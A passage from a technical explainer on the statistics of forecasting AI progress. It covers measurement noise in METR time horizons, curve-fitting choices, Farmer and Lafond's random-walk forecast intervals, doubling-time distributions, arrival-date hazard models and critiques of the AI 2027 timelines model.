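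For a single human attempt, the log-spread is 0.78 natural-log units, or 0.34 OOM, so about 80% of attempts are within a factor of 2.7 of the true length. The geometric mean of n attempts has a log-spread of 0.78/√n, so four attempts halve it. METR also compared researchers' estimates of length with the times people later took and found a log-spread of 1.05 natural-log units, or 0.46 OOM, which means 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 3.8.

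The proportional model passed the check. Its residuals looked acceptable on quantile plots, which compare them with a normal distribution, and METR saw no clear change in spread with task length. METR separately remarked that using arithmetic rather than geometric means would make human times about 25% longer, which agrees with the estimated log-spread. Log-normal noise with a log-spread of 0.78 predicts a difference of 16% with two attempts per task, 22% with three and 26% with four.

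This is weaker evidence for the longest tasks. Human times are available for only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, so a wider spread among those tasks would be hard to see. The check also can't detect an error that all the human times share. For instance, METR's contractors know less about the context of a task than professionals doing similar work in their own jobs, so the human times are probably too long.

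Independent errors partly average out over many tasks, and including them widened the horizons' intervals by only 14% in ErnestScribbler's analysis. An error shared across tasks does not average out, so it can widen an interval much more. For example, if the bootstrap interval is ×/÷ 2 and the interval for the shared error is ×/÷ 2.3 at the same confidence level, the combined interval is ×/÷ 3.

Even independent noise can bias the result. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths are disproportionately those whose lengths are too high. As an illustration, suppose the true lengths are log-normal with a median of 15 minutes and a log-spread of 2.5 natural-log units, and that researchers' estimates have noise of 1.05. The best guess for the logarithm of a true length then moves towards the centre, keeping this share of the distance:

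2.5² / (2.5² + 1.05²) = 0.85

An estimate of 16 hours is 64 times the 15-minute median. Tasks with that estimate typically have a true length of 64^0.85, or about 34, times the median, which is about 8.6 hours. A model that succeeds at half of these tasks will appear to have a horizon nearly twice as long as its true one.

In one of two attempts to measure this bias, METR capped every task's length at 8 hours, which reduced recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%. Some horizons stayed above 8 hours, so gross overestimates of a few long tasks can't fully explain them.

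The other, called SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), adds more noise to the task lengths, observes how the horizons change, and extrapolates the trend back to zero noise. METR created 200 noisy versions of the data at each noise level and fitted an exponential curve to the results. The corrected horizon for Opus 4.6 is 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the original. But adding about as much noise as the data already contain had effects ranging from no change to a 150% increase, so the correction is very uncertain. METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere between 0 and 60%. For models before Opus 4.5, the correction to the 50% horizon was small.

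Including failed human attempts has the opposite effect, raising horizons by 28–47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis. Someone who gives up on a task after six hours provides some evidence that it takes longer than six hours, but METR leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. The two corrections would partly cancel for a model like Opus 4.6, so applying only one could make the estimate worse.

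### Changing the success curve

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail even those. One such failure has a large effect on the fit, because a failure that the curve gave a 0.1% chance reduces the log-likelihood by 6.9, ten times as much as one it gave a 50% chance. The fitted slope becomes shallower as a result, which raises the 50% horizon of a strong model and lowers its 80% horizon.

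METR demonstrated the problem by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

METR then tried about ten alternatives, including a Cauchy curve, whose heavy tails reduce the influence of failures on easy tasks, and a Weibull curve, which models failure the way survival studies model death. Others capped the chance of success at 99.5%, gave every AI model the same slope, or minimised squared errors instead of maximising the likelihood. Non-parametric methods, such as rolling averages and splines, assumed no particular formula. Across the reasonable methods, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Other models' horizons generally varied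 less.

The table compares four of the curves for Opus 4.6. METR published the SIMEX-corrected values and the percentage change the correction caused, which together give the approximate uncorrected values.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 50%, corrected for noise | 80% horizon | 80%, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 12.0 h | 7.6 h | 70 min | 76 min |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 h | 7.1 h | 77 min | 85 min |
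| Logistic, same slope for every model | 8.4 h | 7.9 h | 96 min | 90 min |
| Weibull | 11.2 h | 6.8 h | 68 min | 74 min |

Correcting for noise narrows the range of the four 50% horizons from 8.4–12 hours to 6.8–7.9 hours. Part of the apparent disagreement between the curves may therefore come from their different sensitivity to errors in task length. The correction couldn't produce a 50% horizon for the non-parametric local regression, because with added noise its fitted curve sometimes never fell to 50%.

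To compare the curves, METR left out one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and predicted the model's results on the missing family. The logistic with a common slope had the lowest error on both measures METR used, with Weibull, local regression and most of the other logistic versions close behind. A common slope works well because it uses results from every model, whereas a slope for Opus 4.6 alone depends on the few tasks that are hard for it. The common slope is about 0.84, compared with 0.6 for Opus 4.6 alone, which makes the estimated horizon 30% lower. Fithian's more flexible curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's method.

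These tests favour the lower figure for Opus 4.6, but they aren't decisive because most of the held-out tasks are much shorter than its horizon. A curve can predict those tasks well and still be wrong about a 12-hour task. All the reasonable curves give estimates inside the bootstrap interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

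### Confidence classes for training compute

Training compute has no equivalent of the bootstrap, because researchers often have to infer it from a few published details about hardware, training time or model size. According to the documentation for its database of AI models, Epoch AI instead sorts estimates into confidence classes, each with a 90% interval stated as a factor. The last column below is illustrative and assumes log-normal errors.

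| Class | 90% interval | Log-spread | Chance that a model listed at 5 × 10^24 FLOP really exceeds 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | ×/÷ 3 | 0.29 OOM | 15% |
| Likely | ×/÷ 10 | 0.61 OOM | 31% |
| Speculative | ×/÷ 31 | 0.91 OOM | 37% |

Within a class, the error is proportional to the estimate by definition, so a "likely" estimate has the same interval ratio at 10^20 FLOP as at 10^26. Across the whole database, the ratio can depend on size. If developers disclose less about their largest models, more of those models will be in the "speculative" class, and the typical error will grow faster than the estimate. Comparing the share of large and small models in that class would show whether this happens.

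These errors also affect counts of models above a threshold. When more models lie just below the threshold than just above it, errors move more models over it than under it, so the database will tend to list too many above it.

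## How forecast intervals widen with time

Even if today's best model is measured to within a factor of two, forecast intervals should widen with each further year, because events push the quantity off its trend and the forecaster doesn't know the trend's slope exactly. How fast they should widen depends mainly on whether the disturbances fade or last.

### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

Let y be the natural logarithm of the quantity, so that steady exponential growth is a straight line. The simplest model adds fresh noise around that line each year:

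y_t = y₀ + μt + e_t

Here μ is the growth rate in natural-log units a year, and e_t has no effect on later years. A random walk with drift instead starts each year from the previous year's value:

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

The shock n_t is now part of every later value. If a new training method doubles time horizons ahead of schedule, the gain persists under the random walk, while the fixed line implies that the next models will fall back to the trend. Developers rarely forget a method that works, which favours the random walk. Measurement error behaves more like e_t, because chance error in one model's score mostly doesn't carry over to the next model's.

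The choice between a fitted line and a random walk also moves the centre of the forecast. If the latest value is twice what the line gives for today, a random-walk forecast with the same slope will be twice the line's forecast at every future date, because it starts from the latest value rather than from the line.

### The variance of the forecast error

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, work out how far off random-walk forecasts should be. The forecaster estimates the growth rate as the average of the last m yearly changes. The values in between cancel, which leaves

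μ̂ = (y_t − y_{t−m}) / m

The forecast for τ years ahead is y_t + μ̂τ. Subtracting it from the value that the random walk actually reaches gives

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (n_{t+1} + … + n_{t+τ})

If the yearly shocks are independent and normal with standard deviation K, the τ future shocks have a total variance of K²τ. The estimate μ̂ is an average of m past changes, so its variance is K²/m, and multiplying the estimate by τ multiplies that variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add:

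variance of the log error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term in the brackets comes from future shocks, and it would remain even if the forecaster knew the growth rate exactly. On its own, it makes the interval's width on a log scale grow with the square root of time. The τ²/m term comes from estimating the growth rate from a short record, and on its own it makes that width grow in proportion to time. The two terms are equal when τ = m, meaning the forecast reaches as far forward as the data reach back.

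The forecaster must also estimate K from the same m changes. The error divided by the estimated K and by √(τ + τ²/m) then follows a Student-t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom instead of a normal one. With ten past changes, a 90% interval extends 1.83 standard deviations on either side of the centre rather than 1.645.

As an illustration, take K = 0.5 natural-log units and m = 10. One year ahead, the standard deviation is 0.5 × √1.1 = 0.52, so the 90% interval is ×/÷ e^(1.83 × 0.52), or ×/÷ 2.6. Four years ahead, the standard deviation is 0.5 × √5.6 = 1.18 and the interval is ×/÷ 8.7. The table compares these intervals with those from a fixed line through eleven yearly values whose changes have the same standard deviation. (Each change is then the difference between two errors, so e_t has a standard deviation of 0.5/√2 = 0.35.)

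| Years ahead | 90% interval, fixed line | 90% interval, random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ×/÷ 2.2 | ×/÷ 2.6 |
| 2 | ×/÷ 2.2 | ×/÷ 4.1 |
| 4 | ×/÷ 2.4 | ×/÷ 8.7 |
| 10 | ×/÷ 3.2 | ×/÷ 60 |

The slope of the fixed line is uncertain, so the line's interval would also eventually widen in proportion to time. But the slope's standard error is only 0.034 a year, compared with 0.158 for the random walk. Anyone who fits a line by ordinary regression and relies on the software's standard errors is assuming that shocks fade.

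Error in measuring the starting level also widens the interval, but it matters mainly for short forecasts. METR's intervals imply a log-spread of about 0.35 for each measurement, for models up to Claude Opus 4.5. With that spread, the variance in the example rises by 54% at one year and by 19% at four years.

Converted back to ordinary units, the forecast has a log-Student-t distribution, whose mean is infinite no matter how small K is. Farmer and Lafond therefore forecast the median, which has the further advantage that they can calculate it without K.

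### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on unit costs, for which μ is negative. They collected 66 series, from transistors to Japanese beer, and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. For the other 53, they started from each possible past year, estimated μ and K from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast the later years in the series, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

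Farmer and Lafond divided each forecast error by the estimated K and by √(τ + τ²/m). This put milk and DNA sequencing on the same scale, so the two could pool errors across all technologies and forecast horizons. If the theory holds, the pooled errors should follow a single Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom. The mean squared errors grew roughly in proportion to τ + τ²/m, but they were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce.

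The explanation they adopted is that a good or bad year tends to carry over into the next one. They replaced the independent shock with

n_t = v_t + θv_{t−1}

where v_t is new each year and θ is the share that carries over. A value of 0.63 for θ reproduced the size of the errors at almost every distance, and the rescaled errors then fell close to the predicted curve. In the illustration with K = 0.5, this leaves the one-year interval at ×/÷ 2.6 but widens the four-year interval from ×/÷ 8.7 to about ×/÷ 16. (The formula is only approximate for so short a record.)

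In Farmer and Lafond's forecast of solar panel prices, this correction raises the chance that the 2030 price will be above the 2013 level from 1.3%, assuming independent shocks, to about 5%. They used 33 yearly changes to 2013 and estimated that prices fell by about 10% a year, with K = 0.15. Their median forecast for 2030 is 82% below the 2013 price.

The value of θ is less certain than it would be with 6,391 independent forecasts, because forecasts from neighbouring years share most of their data. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by running the same procedure on thousands of simulated datasets with the same overlaps. The real errors were consistent with a θ of 0.63 but not with 0.25 or 0. However, when they estimated θ directly from the individual series, the average was only 0.25. They chose 0.63 because it matches the forecast errors, so it may also compensate for other faults in the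 model, such as not allowing growth rates to change.

They found little evidence of heavy tails, but they were comparing against a Student-t curve, which already has heavier tails than a normal. When they simulated shocks with heavier tails, the errors grew mostly at short forecast horizons, whereas the errors they needed to explain were just as large at long ones. For a quantity with a long record, this supports a distribution close to log-normal. With only five or ten past changes, a forecaster should use the Student-t.

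Farmer and Lafond used each complete series to decide whether a technology was improving, which nobody could have done at the time of the forecast. The 13 technologies they dropped from their test include nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Someone who has just noticed a promising trend can't rule out the same outcome, so their errors will probably be larger than those in the test.

The test also used unit costs. Farmer and Lafond's exploratory work suggests that the amount of a technology produced departs from exponential growth more systematically than its cost does. Training compute is closer to an amount produced than to a unit cost, because it depends on how much developers choose to spend.

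### Faster progress is less predictable

Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. Farmer and Lafond fitted K = 0.02 + 0.76r, where K is the size of the shocks and r is the yearly rate of improvement in natural-log units. The fit accounts for 87% of the variance in K.

| Technology | Improvement a year, r | Yearly noise, K |
|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Solar panels | 0.10 | 0.15 |
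| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this pattern in advance. They suggest that investment in technology may involve a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations.

AI time horizons have grown faster than anything in the table. METR estimates a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, which gives r = 1.29. At that r, the fitted line gives a K of about 1.0, and an alternative curve that Farmer and Lafond fitted on log scales gives 0.61. With seven past changes and independent shocks, the 90% interval two years ahead would be ×/÷ 23 for the higher K and ×/÷ 6.7 for the lower. Both values of K are only rough guides, because they extrapolate well beyond the technologies in the sample and from costs to capabilities, but they suggest that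 K = 0.5 is too low for time horizons.

### Uncertain growth rates and uncertain doubling times

AI forecasters often leave out the yearly shocks and put a distribution on the growth rate alone. If the growth rate is normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, the level after τ years is log-normal, with a mean of e^(μτ + s²τ²/2) times the current level. This mean is finite, but the τ² term makes it grow faster than any exponential.

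Uncertainty about the doubling time makes the forecast interval widen with time. Lifland and Jurkovic gave the doubling time of the 80% time horizon a log-normal distribution with a stated median of 4.5 months and an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months. Over 36 months, a doubling time of 4.5 months gives 8 doublings, or 256-fold growth. A doubling time of 9 months gives 4 doublings, or 16-fold growth, and one of 2.5 months gives 14.4 doublings, or about 21,600-fold growth. The upper end is 84 times the central value, and the lower end is one sixteenth of it.

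(The geometric mean of 2.5 and 9 is 4.74, not 4.5, so a log-normal fitted to the interval has a median growth of about 190-fold.)

If the doubling time D, in months, is log-normal, the mean growth over 36 months is infinite. The number of doublings, 36/D, is also log-normal because the reciprocal of a log-normal quantity is log-normal, so the growth factor is 2 raised to a log-normal power. Very short doubling times are rare, but as the doubling time shrinks, the growth factor rises faster than the probability falls.

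The table compares this with a normal growth rate that has the same 80% interval after 36 months. The calculations are illustrative.

| Growth over 36 months | Log-normal doubling time | Normal growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% quantile | 16 | 16 |
| Median | 190 | 590 |
| 90% quantile | 21,600 | 21,600 |
| 99% quantile | 2 × 10^7 | 4 × 10^5 |
| 99.9% quantile | 5 × 10^10 | 3.5 × 10^6 |
| Mean | Infinite | 31,000 |

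Neither version is clearly right. The normal distribution for the growth rate gives a 1.2% chance that time horizons shrink, and the log-normal distribution for the doubling time gives a 0.1% chance that they double at least every month or so for three years. A forecaster who needs a mean could set a minimum doubling time they are willing to defend. If only the quantiles matter, the more important difference is in the median, which differs by a factor of three between the two versions even though the interval is the same.

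If only the growth rate is uncertain, the ratio of the forecast interval's upper end to its lower end multiplies by a constant factor each year. For a doubling time of 2.5 to 9 months, that factor is 11, so the ratio is 11 after one year, about 120 after two and about 1,350 after three. After one month it is only 1.2, so leaving out the shocks makes the near future look too predictable. Lifland and Jurkovic also treated the current time horizon, 15 minutes, as exact.

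In the April 2025 version, Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to growth in which each takes 10% more. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the three cases give growth over 36 months of 256-fold, about 40,000-fold and about 72-fold, respectively.

If each doubling of the time horizon is 10% quicker than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the first doubling time. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite within 36 months if the first doubling takes less than 3.6 months. Lifland's model put a 29% probability on a first doubling that short and a 45% probability on doublings getting quicker in this way. If these inputs are independent, the chance of an infinite time horizon within three years is about 13%, before the model adds any speed-up from AI doing AI research.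 An infinite value is less absurd for a time horizon than for most quantities. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) notes that an artificial general intelligence could technically have an infinite time horizon. In May 2025, Lifland replaced the fixed 45% with a probability that starts lower and rises as the time horizon lengthens.

### Three doubling times from one series

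Lifland and Jurkovic set their interval by judgment rather than statistical estimation. They weighed doubling times of 7 months for 2019 to 2025, 3.5 months from 2024 onwards, and 2.5 months on another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. They considered the longer trends more robust, but the recent ones were faster.

METR published a similar spread in January 2026, after enlarging its task suite. The doubling time depends heavily on which models the fit includes.

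| Models released | Doubling time | Growth over two years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 300-fold |

METR gives a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023. Over two years, this corresponds to growth of between 23-fold and 114-fold, a ratio of 5. Two-year growth differs by a factor of 23 between the time windows with the fastest and slowest trends, and the doubling times for both windows lie outside the interval for the trend since 2023.

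Over two years, the three windows give 3.7, 5.6 and 8.2 doublings. With equal weights, the variance between them is 3.5. If METR's interval is a 95% interval, the sampling variance for the middle window is 0.34, about a tenth as much. A forecast based on that window alone would have a 90% interval of about ×/÷ 2, and giving all three windows equal weight widens it to about ×/÷ 9.

The interval is narrow because it reflects only METR's resampling of tasks. It doesn't cover the possibility that future growth will be much faster or slower than growth since 2023. It also doesn't fully cover changes to the suite, since METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one, mainly because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's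 rose by 55%. The shorter doubling time raises two-year growth from 21-fold to 48-fold.

The forecast also depends on how the forecaster combines the windows. Averaging the three doubling times gives 139 days, which implies 39-fold growth over two years. Averaging the three growth factors gives 121-fold growth. Averaging the numbers of doublings gives 58-fold growth, which is the geometric mean of the three forecasts and the usual choice for a central estimate on a log scale.

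#### Long windows or short ones

Farmer and Lafond found that hindcast errors kept falling as they lengthened the window from 4 to 16 yearly changes, as expected if growth rates are steady. On this evidence, a forecaster would use the longest series available, which gives the slowest of METR's rates, but start from the latest model rather than from the fitted line.

The case for the short window is that growth has really sped up. *METR time horizons now 10x year* cites the January update as confirmation and calculates that growth rose from about 3.3-fold a year to about tenfold. But the update is far from independent evidence, because it re-estimates many of the same models using mostly the same tasks. METR's original paper expressed low confidence in the trend for 2024 and 2025 because only seven frontier models came out in that period.

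Lasting shocks can also look like a change in slope. As a rough check, suppose time horizons follow a random walk with a constant growth rate and a K of 1. The difference between average growth over the last two years and over all seven would then have a standard deviation of √(1/2 − 1/7) = 0.60 a year. The actual difference is 2.86 − 1.29 = 1.57, or 2.6 standard deviations. If shocks carry over as they do in Farmer and Lafond's data, it is 2.2 standard deviations. This is still evidence of a speed-up, but it is weaker than the regression intervals suggest, and weaker again because people chose the recent window after noticing that it was steep.

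Forecasts from short windows are also more sensitive to errors in the newest measurements. Suppose the latest model's measured time horizon is twice its true value, and the forecaster draws a line through the first and last points. A two-year forecast will be four times too high with a two-year window, but only 2.4 times with a seven-year one. This mattered in early 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to be far above the old trend. Lee concluded from its interval of 5 to 66 hours that nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found the model slightly above the post-2024 trend at a 50% success rate, and on or slightly below it at 80%.

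A more disciplined way to choose a window is to include a change of slope only if it improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits seven shapes to measures of AI capability: one straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line that can bend once, and four smoothly accelerating curves. It decides whether to include the bend using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each extra parameter. With 11 frontier models, the number in METR's new suite, a bend that adds two parameters must make the data at least 11 times as likely as a straight line does. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models have another advantage, because the split has a technical basis and doesn't depend on where the data happen to look steeper.

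Events since January favour the shorter windows. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had an estimated time horizon of 320 minutes. Nine months later, doubling times of 89, 131 and 196 days would give horizons of about 45, 23 and 14 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a 40-hour working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. These figures come from the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added, so the start and end of the comparison were measured on different sets of tasks. A twofold difference in either measurement would be enough to reconcile the result with a doubling time of 131 days. Reconciling it with 196 days is harder, but possible.

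### When the growth rate itself shifts

All these calculations assume a growth rate that is unknown but constant. If it also drifts, errors grow faster than the formula allows. Suppose that μ changes by a random amount each year, with standard deviation w. A change next year affects every later year, so early changes count many times over, and the extra variance after τ years is

w² × τ(τ + 1)(2τ + 1) / 6

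For large τ this grows as τ³. With w = 0.3, and K = 0.5 and m = 10 as before, the total variance is a third higher at one year (0.37 instead of 0.28) and nearly three times as high at four years (4.1 instead of 1.4). Farmer and Lafond point out that such processes are easy to construct. They saw no strong sign of them in their hindcasts, although their data contained several clear breaks in trend.

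AI may be an exception, because AI systems now help to develop their successors. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR study of Anthropic's internal data. On the company's own capability index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. A trend with a doubling time of 131 days grows 48-fold in two years. If it became 1.9 times as fast, it would grow about 1,600-fold, and the ends of the interval would give about 330-fold and 51,000-fold.

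That conversion is only illustrative, since the index isn't a time horizon. There are also reasons to discount it. METR put the plausible range for the overall speed-up at 1.3 to 3 and warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also kept most of the evidence that METR considered most useful out of the published report. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that part of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. Naam also cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

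Growth can also slow. In its original paper, METR expected training for agentic work and the automation of AI research to speed up the trend, and thought limits on scaling compute could slow it. METR fits an exponential because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR doesn't use a logistic curve, which would level off, because the data show no slowing yet and small changes in the data would change the estimated ceiling enormously. A forecaster therefore can't use the quality of the fit so far to decide how much probability to give to a slowdown.

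Naam's main objection is that benchmark trends overstate progress on real work. He estimates from data OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer. A constant gap of that size would lower a forecast of real-world ability by about five doublings without widening its interval. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies. Four months is too short to establish a growth rate, for the same reasons that METR's short windows are unreliable. If the two rates do differ, though, the gap will widen every year, and an interval fitted to the benchmark trend will be too narrow for forecasting real work.

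## From levels to arrival dates

Forecasters often want to know when a quantity will pass a threshold, not how large it will be on a given date. If the quantity grows at a steady, known rate, a single division converts one question into the other:

wait = ln(T/L) / g

where L is today's level, T is the threshold and g is the growth rate in natural-log units a year. If the forecaster's belief about T is log-normal with median M and log-spread σ, then ln T is normal, so the wait is normal too. Its mean is ln(M/L)/g and its standard deviation is σ/g.

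Suppose that the largest training run today uses 10^27 FLOP and that this grows 4.5-fold, or 0.65 orders of magnitude (OOM), a year. Suppose also that a forecaster's median estimate of the compute needed to train transformative AI is 10^30 FLOP, with a standard deviation of 1.5 OOM. The median wait is then 4.6 years, with a standard deviation of 2.3 years. The normal curve puts 2.3% of its probability on a negative wait, which would mean that a big enough run has already happened. If it clearly hasn't, the forecaster truncates the curve at zero.

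Even a power-law tail in the compute requirement produces only an exponential tail in the arrival date. Very late dates come mostly from uncertainty about the growth rate g, because the wait is proportional to 1/g. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, the same three orders of magnitude would take 17 years.

### When the path is noisy

Suppose instead that the logarithm of the level follows a continuous-time random walk with drift μ and yearly noise K. Let d be the distance to the threshold, ln(T/L). The time of the first crossing then has an inverse Gaussian distribution, with two parameters:

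mean m = d/μ

shape λ = d²/K²

The chance of a crossing by time t is

F(t) = Φ((μt − d)/(K√t)) + e^(2μd/K²) × Φ(−(μt + d)/(K√t))

The part before the plus sign is the chance that the level is above the threshold at time t. The rest accounts for paths that crossed earlier and have since fallen back.

For example, if a time horizon must grow 100-fold, with a doubling time of 131 days and K = 1, then d is 4.6 and μ is 1.93, so m is 2.4 years and λ is 21 years. The median wait is 2.3 years and the 90% interval runs from 1.3 to 3.9 years. Noise spreads the dates out and skews them to the right, but leaves the mean at d/μ. If the trend pointed downwards, the chance of ever crossing the threshold would be e^(−2|μ|d/K²).

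The formula treats the threshold and the growth rate as known. A forecaster who is unsure of them can draw a random value for each, simulate a path, record when it first crosses the threshold, and repeat.

### The chance of arrival, given none so far

Other families describe a waiting time without modelling a level. They differ most clearly in their hazard rate, the chance of arrival per unit of time given no arrival so far. In the illustrative table below, every family gives a 10% chance of arrival within 3.2 years and a 50% chance within 10. The middle columns show the chance of arrival during a given year if nothing has arrived before it.

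| Family | Year 1 | Year 6 | Year 11 | Year 21 | Year 41 | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma, shape 2 (Erlang, two steps) | 1.3% | 7.7% | 10.2% | 12.2% | 13.6% | Year 23 |
| Weibull | 1.6% | 7.5% | 11.1% | 16.5% | 24.3% | Year 21 |
| Log-normal | 0.5% | 8.3% | 8.5% | 7.2% | 5.3% | Year 32 |
| Log-logistic | 1.2% | 8.1% | 9.1% | 7.2% | 4.3% | Year 32 |
| Inverse Gaussian | 0.1% | 8.6% | 7.6% | 5.9% | 4.5% | Year 37 |

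An Erlang distribution describes the total wait for several breakthroughs that must happen in sequence, each with the same constant hazard once the previous one has happened. With one breakthrough, it is the exponential distribution, whose hazard never changes. With more, the overall hazard starts at zero and rises towards the hazard of a single breakthrough, because after a long wait only the last one is likely to be missing. The gamma distribution extends this to fractional numbers of breakthroughs.

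A Weibull hazard is proportional to a power of the elapsed time. When the exponent is positive, as here, the hazard keeps rising, which suits a project whose resources keep growing. The log-normal and log-logistic hazards rise and then fall towards zero. The inverse Gaussian hazard also rises and then falls, but it levels off at μ²/(2K²), here 2.2% a year, because the trend continues to move the level towards the threshold however much time has passed.

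The log-normal's hazard peaks in about year 8, so a forecaster who uses it implies that, after year 8, each further year without arrival makes arrival in the following year less likely. Learning about the problem's difficulty can justify this. Suppose a forecaster thinks a problem is equally likely to be easy, with a 20% chance of being solved each year, or hard, with a 2% chance. The hazard starts at 11%. After ten years without a solution, the problem is probably hard and the hazard is 4%, although the annual chances for easy and hard problems haven't changed. A slowdown in investment or computing power would also lower the hazard.

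Someone who expects resources to keep growing whatever happens might accept a temporary fall but should reject a fall towards zero. A gamma or Weibull describes that person's view better, perhaps with a separate probability that the event never happens.

Published forecasts show this rise and fall in the hazard. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* discusses a distribution from Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. With a little under three years of the current term left, these figures imply a hazard of about 11% a year for the rest of this term, 15% in the next and 10% in the one after.

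### A date has no natural zero

A log-normal describes a quantity with a true zero, which a calendar date lacks. To use one for an arrival date, a forecaster has to model the waiting time from a stated starting point. One input to the *AI 2027* forecast is the date on which AI would saturate the RE-Bench research tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic list Lifland's belief as a log-normal with an 80% interval from 1 September 2025 to 1 January 2031, but their table gives no starting point. The choice of starting point moves the median by up to two years.

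| Start of the wait | 80% interval | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | 1 to 65 months | April 2026 |
| 1 April 2025 | 5 to 69 months | October 2026 |
| 1 January 2025 | 8 to 72 months | January 2027 |
| The year 0 | 2,025.7 to 2,031 years | April 2028 |

Taking the logarithm of the calendar year, as in the last row, gives a nearly normal distribution because the interval is tiny compared with 2,000 years.

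If a forecaster states three dates, the start that would make them fit a log-normal is

s = (ab − m²) / (a + b − 2m)

where a, m and b are the 10%, 50% and 90% dates, in years from any reference point. According to Forethought, Kokotajlo's are about 1, 4 and 25 years away, which gives s = 0.5. A log-normal wait beginning about six months after the essay would match them, so one that begins at the time of writing is a fair approximation.

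Forecasts based on past failure also depend on the chosen start year. A report from the foundation Open Philanthropy begins with Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with an unknown chance of success. After n failures, the rule gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of success in the next trial. Counting from 1956, when the field of AI got its name, gives 1.4% for 2026. Counting from 2012, the year of AlexNet, gives 6.3%. The report identifies severe problems with this simple calculation and replaces it with a wider family of update rules.

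### How *AI 2027* arrived at its dates

The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods extends METR's trend in time horizons. In Lifland's median estimate, the required time horizon was 16.3 doublings away. If each doubling takes the same time, and that time is log-normal with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months, the wait is log-normal too. Its median is 77 months and its 80% interval runs from 41 to 147 months. Counting from March 2025, the median date is August 2031.

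The model's published median was August 2027, four years earlier. The model assumed that AI would speed up its own development, and it included a 45% probability that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last. The table shows how much this shortens the wait when the doubling time starts at 4.5 months.

| Time horizon required | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
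| 1 month | 42 months | 28 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years | 104 months | 41 months |

If the doubling time is constant, Lifland's 80% interval for the requirement accounts for 62 months of uncertainty in the arrival date. If each doubling is faster than the last, the same interval accounts for only 13 months, and any requirement, however long, would be met within 45 months.

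Critics of the model objected that the curve reaches infinity on a date that doesn't depend on today's time horizon. If AI in 2025 had managed only tasks of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the 10-year requirement would still be less than 45 months away, a delay of only eight months. Lifland replied that the probability that doublings speed up should depend on the starting point, so anyone who assumes a far shorter time horizon should lower that probability. This is a fair answer to the 15-nanosecond example, but it doesn't remove the compression in the table, which occurs even with AI's actual time horizon.

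The critics also asked for evidence for this curve over others that grow faster than exponentially. Lifland and Jurkovic had cited METR's recent speed-up, the intuition that going from one month to two is easier than from one day to two, and a shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it. They later withdrew the argument about delays. If older models waited longer for release, release dates make the trend look faster than it is. In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement, which they considered unavoidable with so little evidence. The forecast's dates are therefore best read as consequences of stated beliefs, with far less empirical support than METR's trend has.

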